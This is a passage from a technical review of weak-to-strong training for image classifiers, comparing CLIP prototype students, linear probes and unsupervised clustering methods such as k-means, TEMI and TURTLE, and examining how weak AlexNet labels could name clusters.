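|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CvT-13 | 51.33% | 62.19% | 65.89% | 64.50% | 71.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 55.22% | 64.28% | 66.80% | 65.71% | 72.25% |
| ResNet-26 | 57.20% | 64.19% | 67.26% | 66.43% | 71.84% |
| ResNet-34 | 59.96% | 64.72% | 68.53% | 67.34% | 72.06% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 69.47% | 69.50% | 71.53% | 69.31% | 72.47% |

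Supervisor accuracy rises by 18 points from the worst supervisor to the best, while the first linear probe improves by 7.3 points, the second by 5.6, and the prototypes by only 0.6. The prototypes' gain is smaller than the sampling error on Clipart's roughly 2,900 test images, which is about 0.8 points. Their lead over the second probe shrinks from 6.0 points with CvT-13 to 0.9 with ConvNeXt-Tiny. Something about the prototypes apparently makes up for poor labels and helps less as the labels improve.

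PGR is misleading for these results. With a ceiling of 74.27%, the prototypes' PGR is 90% under CvT-13 and 63% under ConvNeXt-Tiny, so the worst supervisor appears to be the best at eliciting the student's abilities. This happens because, for a fixed student accuracy below the ceiling, the PGR formula always gives a higher value when the supervisor is less accurate.

The simplest explanation for the flat accuracy is that CLIP had most of it before training. If zero-shot CLIP already scored around 70% on Clipart, the supervisors could differ widely and still have little effect. In that case, training on weak labels would have made most of the students in the other columns less accurate than zero-shot CLIP.

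Alternatively, the student may have needed weak labels, but not very accurate ones. A supervisor that is right half the time on 345 classes is far better than chance. If its mistakes are spread over many classes, each prototype may still move in roughly the right direction. All five supervisors would then give similar results, even if the student had started well below 70%. The experiment shows that improving the labels beyond 51% accuracy hardly helped, but not that the labels were unnecessary.

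Prompt tuning complicates the first explanation. It also builds its classifier from class names and compares vectors by cosine similarity, yet its accuracy rose by 4.8 points across the five supervisors and never reached that of the prototypes. Class names alone evidently do not protect a student from bad labels. However, the researchers don't report how they initialized the learned part of the prompt. If they used random vectors, prompt tuning did not start from a good zero-shot classifier.

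Measuring the prototypes' accuracy before any training would help to separate these explanations, as would measuring the accuracy of prototypes that start from random vectors and learn from the same five supervisors. If the random-start prototypes also reached 72%, the class names would be irrelevant.

#### Other CLIP backbones and inconsistent labels

Changing the strong model had a much larger effect than changing the supervisor. In another experiment on Clipart, the prototype student scored 75.12% with a CLIP ViT-B/16 and 79.45% with a ViT-L/16. Its supervisors scored 57.45% and 60.78%. The student's 4.3-point gain is about seven times the effect of replacing the worst of the five supervisors with the best, which suggests that its accuracy depends mostly on CLIP. A better CLIP model probably has both better features and higher zero-shot accuracy, so this result does not show which of the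 two raised the student's accuracy.

All these figures need some caution because the tables contain several inconsistencies. In the test of five supervisors, the prototype row is labelled "CPL (BLIP)", but BLIP is a different vision-language model from CLIP. That table has the same 74.27% ceiling as the main CLIP results, which suggests a labelling error. If the row does show BLIP, the PGRs calculated from it compare BLIP with CLIP's ceiling. The name "ViT-L/16" is also odd, since the large CLIP transformer that Radford and colleagues released is a ViT-L/14.

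The text also attributes to BLIP a second set of results on all six domains, with a caption almost identical to the main table's. The supervisors in this set are 1.9 to 6.9 points less accurate than in the main results, while the prototype students are only 0.1 to 1.7 points less accurate. This fits the pattern on Clipart, but it would be stronger evidence if the student were clearly the same model in both sets.

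On OfficeHome, a smaller dataset of everyday objects in four styles, the prototype student scored 66.98% on clip art, above the ceiling of 65.34%. The printed average for the four styles is 75.36%, but the individual scores average 75.86%. None of these problems would overturn a 20-point gain over CvT-13, but they make differences of a point or less unreliable.

### Quickdraw and unfamiliar drawings

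Quickdraw contains rough sketches of named objects, drawn quickly by players of an online game. The researchers attribute the Quickdraw results to CLIP's lower zero-shot ability on such drawings, which they think differ greatly from its training data. They do not report CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on Quickdraw.

The prototypes' advantage disappears on Quickdraw, as it should if class names account for it elsewhere. The linear probe trained on the supervisor's probabilities reached 48.15%, against 47.96% for the prototypes. This 0.19-point difference is well within the sampling error of about half a point, so the two methods are better regarded as tied, although the researchers describe this as a case where plain distillation works best. In the second set of results, the prototypes were ahead by 1.7 points.

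CLIP's features also seem poorly suited to these drawings. Even when trained on true labels, the strong model reached only 49.92%, barely 3 points more than the supervisor, so a student could gain very little over its supervisor with any method.

Quickdraw has the lowest PGR of the six domains, but the weak labels may have contributed most there. If zero-shot accuracy was far below 48%, much of the student's final accuracy came from the supervisor's labels. PGR does not reflect this because it counts only accuracy above the supervisor's. On Clipart, where the student's PGR was 84%, the labels may have contributed much less. This comparison is tentative without the zero-shot accuracy for both domains. The Quickdraw PGR is also sensitive to small errors, since a half-point error in the student's accuracy would change it by about 16 points.

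### Students that start without class names

Earlier work on vision used students with no text encoder. In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained students with weak supervisors on several image datasets. Many of their headline results come from students that also received the true labels, so those results do not show the effect of weak labels alone. The relevant results come from students that had only the supervisor's predictions.

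Guo and colleagues tested five such pairs of models on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. In one pair, a ShuffleNet-V1 with 72.40% accuracy supervised a ResNet that reached 78.48%. The ResNet reached 79.90% when trained on true labels, so the PGR was 81%. Across the five pairs, PGR ranged from 58% to 89%.

These CIFAR-100 students apparently started from random weights, so they had no pretrained knowledge for the supervisor's labels to elicit. A label-free baseline built on their initial features would perform poorly, yet the students beat their supervisors by 4 to 8 points. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor even when it learns nearly everything about the classes from the supervisor's labels.

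Guo and colleagues, however, followed the usual practice in knowledge distillation and describe no separate set of images for the student, so the supervisors had probably trained on the same images with their true labels. If so, the supervisors would be much more accurate on those images than on test images, and the students would have received many true labels indirectly. The high PGRs are therefore not good evidence of how well students learn from labels that are wrong as often as the supervisor's test accuracy implies.

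Guo and colleagues also used a pretrained student, a ViT-B that had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of ImageNet pictures without labels. With a ResNet-50 supervisor that was 80.36% accurate, the student reached 82.51% on ImageNet, compared with 83.53% when trained on true labels, a PGR of 68%. On iNaturalist, a dataset of more than 8,000 species, it scored 4.6 points higher than its supervisor, a PGR of 58%. Here the researchers finetuned the whole network for 100 passes over the data, so the weak labels could reshape its features. They did not test how well its original features performed without labels.

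Their own contribution was a loss that mixes the supervisor's label with the student's current prediction. Let p_own be the student's probability for its own preferred class and p_weak its probability for the supervisor's preferred class. Without temperature scaling, the weight that their formula gives to the student's prediction simplifies to

β = p_weak / (p_weak + p_own)

This is one half when the two models agree. It is close to zero when the student confidently predicts a different label from the supervisor's, so the loss then relies almost entirely on the supervisor. Guo and colleagues intended the opposite, for a confident student to rely on its own predictions. The new loss improved on plain distillation by only 0.2 to 1.4 points on CIFAR-100, so most of the students' gains over their supervisors do not depend on it.

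### Supervisors faced with unfamiliar or altered images

Two NeurIPS 2025 studies made the supervisor's task harder. In *Robust SuperAlignment*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image meant to make a model misclassify it. They argue that ordinary weak-to-strong training does not make a vision-language model resistant to these attacks because the student normally never sees attacked images. Their method aims to make zero-shot classification more robust by training the strong model without human labels, while refining the supervisor's guidance and weighting parts of it differently. The relevant baseline is the same model's zero-shot accuracy under attack before this training. Resistance to attack is a different ability from classifying ordinary images, so the study does not fill the gap left by the DomainNet experiments.

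In the other study, Jeon and colleagues trained AlexNet supervisors on images from one set of conditions and had them label images from another: wildlife camera photographs from new locations (iWildCam), tissue images from new hospitals (Camelyon17) and satellite images from a different period (FMoW). The student was a linear probe on frozen DINO ViT-B/8 features.

| Dataset | Weak supervisor | Student | Student with RAVEN | Strong ceiling |
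|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.83% | 46.82% | 52.79% | 94.76% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.90% | 67.83% | 73.67% | 97.93% |
| FMoW | 26.18% | 25.68% | 29.46% | 59.72% |

The ordinary students' average PGR was only 1.8%, even though DINO's features could support far higher accuracy. On iWildCam, training on true labels instead of weak ones would have raised the student's accuracy by 48 points. DINO was pretrained on ImageNet, not on these datasets, so the students also lacked the advantage of familiar images.

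Jeon and colleagues propose RAVEN for this problem. The version shown combines three AlexNets that differ only in random seed. The student first learns from images on which all three agree, then adjusts each supervisor's weight according to how well that supervisor's predictions match its own. The most accurate supervisor usually gets the most weight, even without true labels, so information in the student's features can help identify the more accurate supervisors. Still, RAVEN's average PGR was only 16%.

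Jeon and colleagues also found a strong positive correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its student's. In one version of their experiments on artificially degraded ImageNet images, the supervisors' average accuracy ranged from 4.0% to 44.3% over 19 kinds of degradation. The DINO ResNet-50 student's average accuracy was always within 3.4 points of its supervisor's, while training on true labels always gave at least 31.8%. The images changed along with the supervisor's accuracy, so this test is less controlled than the one on Clipart, where only the supervisor changed.

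The prototype student's accuracy barely changed when its supervisor's did, whereas the DINO students' accuracy mostly rose and fell with that of their supervisors. The linear probes on CLIP features were in between. Because the prototype student began as a working classifier, this pattern supports the view that class names supplied much of its accuracy. However, the DINO and Clipart experiments used different images and features, and their supervisors made different kinds of error.

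Jeon and colleagues did not include a label-free baseline, and zero-shot CLIP might not be a strong one. CLIP's ViT-B/16 did no better than guessing on the similar tissue images in PatchCamelyon, so the supervisor's 66.9% on Camelyon17 would probably be hard to beat with zero-shot CLIP.

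## Clustering frozen image features without labels

Clustering can test DINO's features directly. The published result closest to the AlexNet experiment is 58.4% accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, from a DINO network slightly different from that experiment's students. This is 1.8 points above AlexNet and 5.8 points below the ViT-B/8 student. Clustering with newer features and algorithms reaches about 70%.

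A clustering algorithm takes one feature vector per image and, in most studies, the number of classes, and assigns each image a cluster number. Cluster 412 might contain nearly all the herons, but nothing in the output connects it with the word "heron". To measure accuracy, researchers usually match clusters to classes in the way that agrees best with the true labels. This best-match accuracy measures how closely the clusters resemble the classes.

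Many algorithms also favour clusters of roughly equal size. ImageNet suits them well, since its validation set has exactly 50 images per class.

### K-means

K-means, the simplest common method, represents each cluster by the mean of its images' feature vectors. It looks for the assignment that minimises

J = Σ_n ‖h(x_n) − μ_c(n)‖²

where c(n) is the cluster of image n and μ_c is the mean of cluster c. The algorithm starts from rough guesses for the means, assigns every image to the nearest one, recalculates the means, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The result depends on the starting guesses, so researchers often run it several times and keep the lowest J.

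The finished k-means clustering is a linear classifier. Expanding the squared distance shows that the nearest mean is the one with the highest score μ_c·h(x) − ‖μ_c‖²/2, which is a linear probe's score with weight vector μ_c and offset −‖μ_c‖²/2. A probe could therefore produce any boundary that k-means produces, and would often find boundaries that k-means misses.

Suppose two numbers describe each photograph. The first is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and the second is 0 for grass and 3 for snow. Four photographs cover the combinations once each, and k-means must form two clusters. Grouping by animal puts every photograph 1.5 from its cluster's mean, so J is 4 × 2.25 = 9. Grouping by background reduces the distance to 0.5 and J to 1. K-means will separate grass from snow, although a probe with correct labels could separate cats from dogs perfectly.

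Real features show a similar gap. *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić, 2024) ran k-means on CLIP's ResNet-50 features and matched only 33.3% of ImageNet images to their classes. Radford and colleagues' linear probe on the same network reached 73.3% accuracy.

### Training neighbours to agree

In DINO's features, an image's nearest neighbours usually belong to its class. SCAN (Van Gansbeke et al., 2020) and its successor TEMI use nearest neighbours to train a clustering head, a small classifier with one output per cluster. SCAN learns its image features as part of the procedure, while TEMI uses a frozen pretrained network.

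For each image x, the method finds the most similar images in feature space. At each training step, it picks one of these neighbours, x′, and adjusts the head to make x and x′ more likely to be assigned to the same cluster. If p(c|x) is the probability that the head assigns x to cluster c, the probability that x and x′ share a cluster is Σ_c p(c|x) p(c|x′).

A head could make every pair agree by putting all images in one cluster. SCAN prevents this with a term that rewards the use of many clusters. TEMI changes the measure of agreement itself, which in simplified form becomes

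log Σ_c p(c|x) p(c|x′) / p(c)

where p(c) is the share of all images in cluster c. If two images certainly belong to a cluster that holds 1% of the images, the score is log 100, or 4.6. If the cluster holds every image, the score is log 1, or zero. The head therefore gains nothing by merging everything.

TEMI trains 50 heads at once and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Baydar and Akbas (2025), in *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, made two main changes to TEMI. One was to count every image within a set distance as a neighbour, instead of limiting each image to 50 neighbours. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this raised the average number of neighbours to about 941, and 91% of them belonged to the right class.

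They also combine the 50 heads by searching for a single consensus clustering that shares as much information as possible with all of them, then training an ordinary classifier on its cluster numbers. A simple vote would fail because one head's cluster 1 may be another's cluster 5. Combining the heads improved weaker versions of the method by 9 to 11 points on the 100-class subset, but added almost nothing to the final version, whose heads made similar mistakes.

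### TURTLE's search for an easy labelling

Gadetsky and colleagues' method, TURTLE, instead relies on the fact that linear classifiers on pretrained features learn many human categories well. It searches for a labelling of the images that such classifiers can fit with a large margin, meaning a large distance between a boundary and the nearest images on either side.

The search repeats three steps:

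1. A linear classifier with adjustable weights θ gives each image a probability for every cluster. These probabilities, q_θ(x), are the provisional labels.
2. A separate linear classifier trains on these labels for ten steps.
3. TURTLE adjusts θ to make the labels easier for the separate classifier to predict.

The optimisation has two levels because changing the labels also changes the classifier trained on them. Calculating this effect exactly would mean tracing it through the classifier's training, which takes a lot of computation. TURTLE leaves the effect out, on the grounds that small changes to a nearly trained classifier's weights hardly affect its loss. A run on ImageNet took about five minutes from stored features, compared with at least three hours for HUME, an earlier method by two of the same researchers.

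TURTLE can use features from several networks at once. It then averages the provisional labels from each feature space and trains a separate classifier in each. With K networks, it minimises

Σ_k Σ_x CE(w_k·h_k(x), q_θ(x)) − γ Σ_k H(q̄_k)

where h_k(x) is the feature vector from network k, w_k holds the weights of the classifier trained on it, and CE is the cross-entropy between that classifier's predictions and the provisional labels.

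Without the last part, the balance term, TURTLE could put all images in one cluster, which is the easiest labelling. The vector q̄_k gives the average probability of each cluster in feature space k, and its entropy H is highest when all clusters are equally large. Gadetsky and colleagues set the term's weight γ to 10. With two clusters, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 split has 0.33, so the term favours equal clusters even when the true classes are split 90–10.

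The link to margins comes from a proof for a simplified version with two classes. For a given labelling, let w* be the weight vector of the classifier with the largest margin, which equals 1/‖w*‖. Gadetsky and colleagues show that the loss is at least a positive factor times ‖w*‖², so a labelling with a small margin can't have a very low loss. They describe the result as "rather informal", because it applies the long-run behaviour of training to a limited number of steps.

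A division with a large margin doesn't necessarily match the intended classes. In the example of cats and dogs, the boundary between grass and snow has a margin of 1.5, while the boundary between the animals has a margin of only 0.5, so TURTLE would also divide the images by background. Using features from a second network can help, because the division must then have a large margin in both feature spaces. Adding DINOv2's features to CLIP's raised TURTLE's accuracy by 31 points on MNIST and 21 on CIFAR-100.

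### Clustering and class names on the same CLIP features

Gadetsky and colleagues compared TURTLE with zero-shot CLIP on 26 datasets. Using only features from CLIP's ViT-L/14, TURTLE beat the zero-shot classifier on 13. With DINOv2 features added, it won on 15 and was 4 points better on average, with leads over zero-shot CLIP of 35 points on EuroSAT, 21 on MNIST and 20 on Flowers102. Zero-shot CLIP doesn't have the benefit of DINOv2, so the results from CLIP features alone are a fairer test of what class names contribute.

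These experiments compare clustering, class names and true labels using the same network and images, but they don't include a weak-to-strong student. All four methods in the table are linear classifiers on features from CLIP's largest ResNet.

| Dataset | K-means | TURTLE | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear probe on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 82.5% | 95.3% | 76.0% | 98.7% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 60.4% | 80.7% | 57.9% | 95.7% |
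| ImageNet | 50.9% | 60.4% | 73.9% | 83.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 49.8% | 64.1% | 75.9% | 90.6% |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 26.4% | 27.9% | 60.8% | 71.2% |
| Country211 (where a photo was taken) | 11.2% | 12.3% | 29.8% | 40.7% |
| Average over 26 datasets | 53.4% | 60.1% | 63.7% | 82.0% |

TURTLE's average accuracy is within 4 points of zero-shot CLIP's, but the two methods do well on different datasets. On flowers and satellite images, clustering the features recovers the classes well, while matching images to class names works poorly. On facial expressions, using the class names more than doubles the accuracy.

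On ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP, which uses class names, is 13.5 points more accurate than TURTLE's clustering. The gap is wider for CLIP's ResNet-50, where TURTLE reached 41.1%, 15 points below AlexNet, while Radford and colleagues report 59.6% for zero-shot classification.

Across the 26 datasets, TURTLE's accuracy with ViT-L/14 has a correlation of 0.87 with the probe's. On five datasets it comes within 3 points of the probe, which Gadetsky and colleagues take as a sign that labels may be unnecessary when features are good enough. However, one of the five is HatefulMemes, a two-class task where CLIP probes reach at most about 60%, so coming close to the probe there is weak evidence for that view.

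### How well image-only features match ImageNet's classes

Image-only features match ImageNet's classes more closely. The table shows best-match accuracies on all 1,000 classes. The figures for SCAN, TEMI, cluster ensembles and TURTLE on DINOv2 alone are from Baydar and Akbas, and the last two rows are from Gadetsky and colleagues.

| Method | Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | its own, from before DINO | 39.9% |
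| TEMI | DINO ViT-B/16 | 58.4% |
| TEMI | MSN ViT-L/16, another image-only network | 61.6% |
| TURTLE | DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 69.1% |
| Cluster ensembles | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 70.4% |
| K-means | CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 64.8% |
| TURTLE | CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 72.9% |

Baydar and Akbas describe their 70.4% as the first fully unsupervised result above 70% on ImageNet. TURTLE's 72.9% is higher, but Baydar and Akbas exclude methods that use CLIP because its pretraining captions are a form of supervision. Even with DINOv2 features added, TURTLE scored below the 75.5% that Gadetsky and colleagues measured for zero-shot CLIP with ViT-L/14.

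TURTLE's results suggest that image-only features are better suited to clustering than CLIP's. A linear probe is only 2.5 points more accurate on DINOv2 (86.2%) than on CLIP's largest ResNet, but TURTLE is 8.7 points more accurate. This fits Devillers and colleagues' finding that CLIP's features were no better than vision-only ones for clustering. But DINOv2's network is nearly twice as large as the CLIP model and was trained on different images, so training on captions may not explain the difference.

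#### The two DINO students

No published study appears to give a best-match accuracy on all 1,000 classes for DINO ResNet-50 or ViT-B/8, the two networks in the AlexNet experiment. *Clustering via Self-Supervised Diffusion* (2025) uses DINO features from ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 instead. The closest available result is therefore TEMI's 58.4% with ViT-B/16. Another table in Baydar and Akbas's paper lists 61.6% for DINO, but this seems to be a labelling error, since two other tables list that figure for MSN.

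TEMI's result probably underestimates how well ViT-B/8's features could be clustered, because smaller patches usually improve accuracy. Accuracy also depends heavily on the algorithm, so a clustering result is a lower limit on how well the features group the classes. On the 100-class subset, TEMI with DINO ViT-B/16 originally scored 75.1%, and Baydar and Akbas got 79.4% when they repeated the experiment. Switching to DINOv2 features added less than 0.1 points, but their other changes raised accuracy to 93.2%. Two thirds of that gain came from using larger sets of neighbours. They did not test these changes on DINO, whose neighbours may be less reliable.

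Part of the remaining error comes from choosing the wrong neighbours. When Baydar and Akbas used true labels to choose each image's neighbours from its own class, ImageNet accuracy rose from 71.5% to 81.2%. The head received no class labels, only information about which images belonged together.

Accuracy also depends on the number of classes. With DINO ViT-B/16, TEMI reached 80.0% on 50 ImageNet classes, 75.1% on 100 and 73.1% on 200, but only 58.4% on all 1,000, so results on small subsets are a poor guide to the full task.

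Clustering studies usually use all 1.28 million ImageNet training images without their labels, while the AlexNet students had 40,000 images. This difference may not matter much. When Gadetsky and colleagues ran TURTLE on only the test images of each dataset (50,000 for ImageNet), accuracy was nearly the same as with the training images on 24 of the 26 datasets, including ImageNet.

For DINO ResNet-50, the available evidence uses a different score. Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, clustered features from DINO ResNet-50 and a DINO ViT-B with several standard algorithms. They measured adjusted mutual information:

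AMI = (MI − E[MI]) / (mean entropy − E[MI])

MI is the information that the clusters and the true classes share, E[MI] is the amount expected by chance, and the mean entropy is the average of the clusters' and classes' entropies. Random clusters score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1, or 100%, but an AMI score can't be converted into accuracy.

On ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, DINO ResNet-50 scored 70% and ViT-B 72%. When objects appeared on backgrounds from random other photographs, the scores fell to 43% and 61%. The ResNet-50 features apparently mix object and background more than the ViT-B features do, which would make them harder to cluster by object. Across all the datasets, DINO was the best of the self-supervised methods with a ViT-B and the worst with a ResNet-50. Clustering DINO ResNet-50 features might therefore not reach AlexNet's 56.6%,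 but nobody seems to have measured it.

### Where clustering fails

#### Images unlike the pretraining data

Lowe and colleagues tested networks pretrained only on ImageNet, using 26 datasets that differ from it to varying degrees. On photographs of house numbers, the clusters matched the colour and font of the digits more than the digits themselves, which is a sensible way to group the images but not the one used for the labels.

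On the datasets furthest from ImageNet, self-supervised networks scored 4.1 points higher on average than networks trained on ImageNet's labels, excluding one type of self-supervised network that works poorly without finetuning. On ImageNet and similar datasets, they scored 9.8 points lower. Finetuning the self-supervised networks on ImageNet's labels raised their scores on familiar images by 11.1 points but lowered them by 5.8 points on the distant datasets. Training on labels seems to make features better at separating the labelled classes and worse at capturing other distinctions.

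TURTLE's results can be unpredictable. On PatchCamelyon, the two-class set of tissue images, it reached 71.0% with one of CLIP's smaller ResNets but 50.6% with the largest, no better than guessing. Probe accuracy on the two networks differed by less than a point, so the features of both contained the distinction between tumour and healthy tissue. With the larger network, TURTLE presumably found a different division that was easier to fit.

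#### Classes that are too fine or too broad

Fine distinctions are often hard to recover by clustering. Lowe and colleagues clustered photographs from iNaturalist, which covers 10,000 species, and compared the same clusters with labels at seven levels of biological classification. The clusters matched broad groups such as kingdoms and classes well. At the species level, they accounted for at most 10% of the information in the labels, after correction for chance.

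Broader classes aren't always easier, though. Gadetsky and colleagues ran TURTLE on four subsets of ImageNet that have both broad and narrow labels, and it did better with the narrow ones on three of them. They suggest that the images within the broad classes vary too much. Baydar and Akbas found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where their method reached 88.1% accuracy on the 100 classes but only 74.2% on the 20 larger groups that combine them. One group, outdoor scenes, includes clouds, forests, mountains and the sea, which look quite different from one another. Without the consensus step, giving the method true neighbours (images from the same group) raised its accuracy on the 20 groups from 70.6% to 97.1%, so the features could support the broad classes once the method was given information about which images belonged together.

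Best-match accuracy can also penalise a reasonable clustering. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation with Self-supervised Object-centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of sitting and standing people split into separate clusters. If each cluster must match a different class, one of the two counts as a failure.

#### Uneven classes and unknown class counts

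TURTLE's balance term can lower accuracy when classes differ in size. Gadetsky and colleagues found that a well-chosen weight for this term improved accuracy on five datasets with uneven classes, while the choice of weight made little difference on the other 21. Training with test images alone lowered accuracy on two datasets, Caltech101 and Flowers102, both of which have balanced training sets but uneven test sets.

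Nearly all the methods receive the true number of classes. Baydar and Akbas tested wrong numbers on the 100-class ImageNet subset, where their method normally reaches about 93%. Guessing too high lowered accuracy much less than guessing too low. The method scored 92.3% with 120 clusters and 77.6% with 80, where the maximum possible was 80% because 80 clusters can match only 80 classes.

Some algorithms can determine the number of clusters from the data. Lowe and colleagues got their best results with agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, when they supplied the true number of clusters. Without that number, it performed about as well as k-means with the true number. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, did worst, partly because it often left half the images unclustered.

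### Labels behind the settings and the training images

Researchers often choose a clustering algorithm's settings by checking results against true labels. Lowe and colleagues tuned theirs on labelled ImageNet training images and left them unchanged for the other datasets. Only their ImageNet scores therefore involve tuning on labels from the dataset being tested. Baydar and Akbas compared distance limits for neighbours by accuracy on the 100-class subset, and for their final classifier they report the most accurate of several settings. Distance limits from 0.1 to 0.5 made little difference, with accuracies between 92.2% and 92.6%.

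Researchers can also choose settings without labels. For each dataset, Gadetsky and colleagues ran TURTLE with 50 combinations of settings and trained a linear classifier on part of each labelling. They kept the labelling that the classifier predicted best on the remaining images. This labelling was within 1.5 points of the most accurate one on 20 datasets. Lowe and colleagues recommend the silhouette score, which compares each image's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next nearest cluster. The score rose and fell with AMI across their tests, so it can indicate clustering quality when no labels exist.

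The choice of pretraining images is harder to avoid. ImageNet photographs mostly show one object near the centre. Zadaianchuk and colleagues point out that this helps DINO, because the crops it learns to match then usually contain parts of the same object. For photographs with several objects, they located and cropped the most prominent region before clustering DINO's features. The people who collected ImageNet had in effect already done much of this locating and cropping when they chose the photographs.

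DINOv2's 142 million pretraining images create a similar problem on a larger scale. Lowe and colleagues excluded DINOv2 from their study because its training images overlap in subject matter with all the commonly used test datasets. TURTLE's 99.7% on Flowers102, achieved with DINOv2 and CLIP's ResNet-50, may therefore depend considerably on how DINOv2's creators selected its images. On ImageNet, DINO's pretraining on ImageNet photographs helps both clustering and weak-to-strong training, so it gives neither an obvious advantage when they use the same network.

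## Giving clusters their class names

The 58.4% best-match accuracy for clusters of DINO ViT-B/16 features depends on using the true labels to name the clusters. AlexNet's labels could probably supply most of the names instead, because naming a whole cluster takes much less information than labelling each of its images.

### How best-match accuracy works

Researchers first count how many images of each class fall in each cluster. The resulting table is a confusion matrix. Suppose an algorithm sorts 120 photographs, 40 each of herons, cranes and teapots, into three clusters:

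| | Herons | Cranes | Teapots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| Cluster 2 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Cluster 3 | 0 | 16 | 38 |

A pairing gives each cluster a different class. Let C(j, k) be the number of images of class k in cluster j, π(j) the class paired with cluster j, and n the total number of images. Then

best-match accuracy = max over π of [ Σ_j C(j, π(j)) ] / n

*Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Clustering Analysis* (2015) describes this as the standard metric for unsupervised methods. In the example, pairing the largest counts first matches cluster 3 with teapots (38) and cluster 1 with herons (25), leaving cranes (4) for cluster 2. That gives 67 correct images. Matching cluster 1 with cranes and cluster 2 with herons instead gives 20 + 15 + 38 = 73 correct images, or 60.8%.

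Three clusters allow only six pairings, but 1,000 clusters allow 1,000!, a number with 2,568 digits. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. In the example it takes three steps:

1. Replace each count with its shortfall from the largest count in its row. The rows become (0, 5, 25), (0, 11, 13) and (38, 22, 0), and the best pairing is now the one with the lowest total.
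2. Subtract the smallest number in each column from the whole column. This changes only the crane column, which becomes 0, 6, 17. Every pairing uses exactly one entry per column, so all totals fall by the same amount and the best pairing stays the same.
3. Look for a pairing that consists only of zeros. Cluster 1 with cranes, cluster 2 with herons and cluster 3 with teapots is such a pairing. No total can be below zero, so it must be the best.

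If no such pairing exists after the second step, the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until one does. The amount of computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of clusters, which is manageable for 1,000 clusters.

The counts come from the true labels. *Effectiveness of Deep Image Embedding Clustering Methods on Tabular Data* (2022) points out that the metric uses these labels even though the clustering methods are unsupervised. Gadetsky and colleagues also used the Hungarian algorithm to match TURTLE's clusters to the true labels. Someone without true labels would not know which name to give each cluster, so best-match accuracy is not the accuracy of a usable classifier.

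Choosing the best of so many pairings also raises the score slightly by luck. If an algorithm assigned the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to 1,000 clusters at random, a fixed pairing would be right for 0.1% of them. The best pairing would be right for about 3%, because it would use cells of the table that happen to contain one or two images. This effect is too small to explain a score of 58.4%.

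Some researchers report other scores alongside best-match accuracy. As a check, *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) adds two that compare the clusters with the true labels without matching each cluster to a class name. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) scores grouping and naming separately. Its tables list a grouping score for k-means on CLIP features but leave the naming score blank because k-means produces no names.

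### Letting AlexNet's labels choose the names

A fairer test would name the clusters using only the weak labels. Each cluster gets the class AlexNet predicts most often for its images, and a new image gets the class of the cluster it falls into. The only true labels involved are those used to train AlexNet.

No study appears to have used AlexNet's labels to name DINO's clusters by vote, but an example shows what to expect. The students in the AlexNet experiment trained on 40,000 images, about 40 per class. Suppose one cluster contains exactly the 40 herons, and AlexNet is as accurate on them as on the test images (56.6%). The cluster then gets about 23 votes for "heron" and 17 for other classes. The 17 wrong votes can't win even if they all go to the same class, so all 40 images get the correct name, including the 17 that AlexNet mislabelled.

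AlexNet's accuracy must vary between classes, though. If it recognised only 30% of herons, the cluster would get 12 correct votes and 28 wrong ones. "Heron" would still win if the wrong votes were spread over many classes, but it would lose if 13 of them went to "crane".

Now suppose the cluster is only 60% pure, with 24 herons and 16 other images. At 56.6% accuracy, the herons contribute about 13.6 votes for "heron" on average. If the other images come from many classes, none of those classes is likely to get more than a few votes. The hardest case is when all 16 are cranes, which contribute about 9.1 votes for "crane" on average.

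"Heron" still leads on average, but it can lose by chance. If AlexNet's mistakes are independent and scattered over other classes, "crane" would win in about 8% of such clusters. "Crane" would also win on average if it made up more than about 43% of AlexNet's wrong labels for herons and AlexNet did not mislabel cranes as herons as readily. Equally common confusion in both directions would not reverse the result, because the cluster contains more herons than cranes.

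Even when this cluster gets the right name, that name is correct for only 24 of its 40 images (60%). AlexNet alone would have been right for about 57% of them. Voting therefore helps a lot in pure clusters and very little in mixed ones, and its accuracy can't exceed the average purity of the clusters.

That limit can be higher than best-match accuracy, because two clusters can have the same name. In the example with three clusters, voting with the true labels would name clusters 1 and 2 "heron" and cluster 3 "teapot". This would label 25 + 15 + 38 = 78 images correctly, or 65%, compared with 73 images for the best pairing. But no cluster would be named "crane", so the classifier would get every crane wrong. Applying the Hungarian algorithm to AlexNet's votes would use each name once, but would lower accuracy somewhat in cases like this one.

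### When the vote fails

If a cluster contains two classes in equal numbers, any name it gets will be correct for at most half of its images. With 20 herons and 20 cranes, each class gets about 11 correct votes, so the winning name is effectively random. A probe trained on the same labels might do better, because it can place a boundary inside the cluster if the features separate the two classes.

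Splitting a class does less harm. If herons in flight and herons in water form separate clusters, both can take the name "heron". But the number of clusters usually equals the number of classes, so splitting one class leaves too few clusters for the others. Small clusters also get fewer votes, which makes a wrong name more likely.

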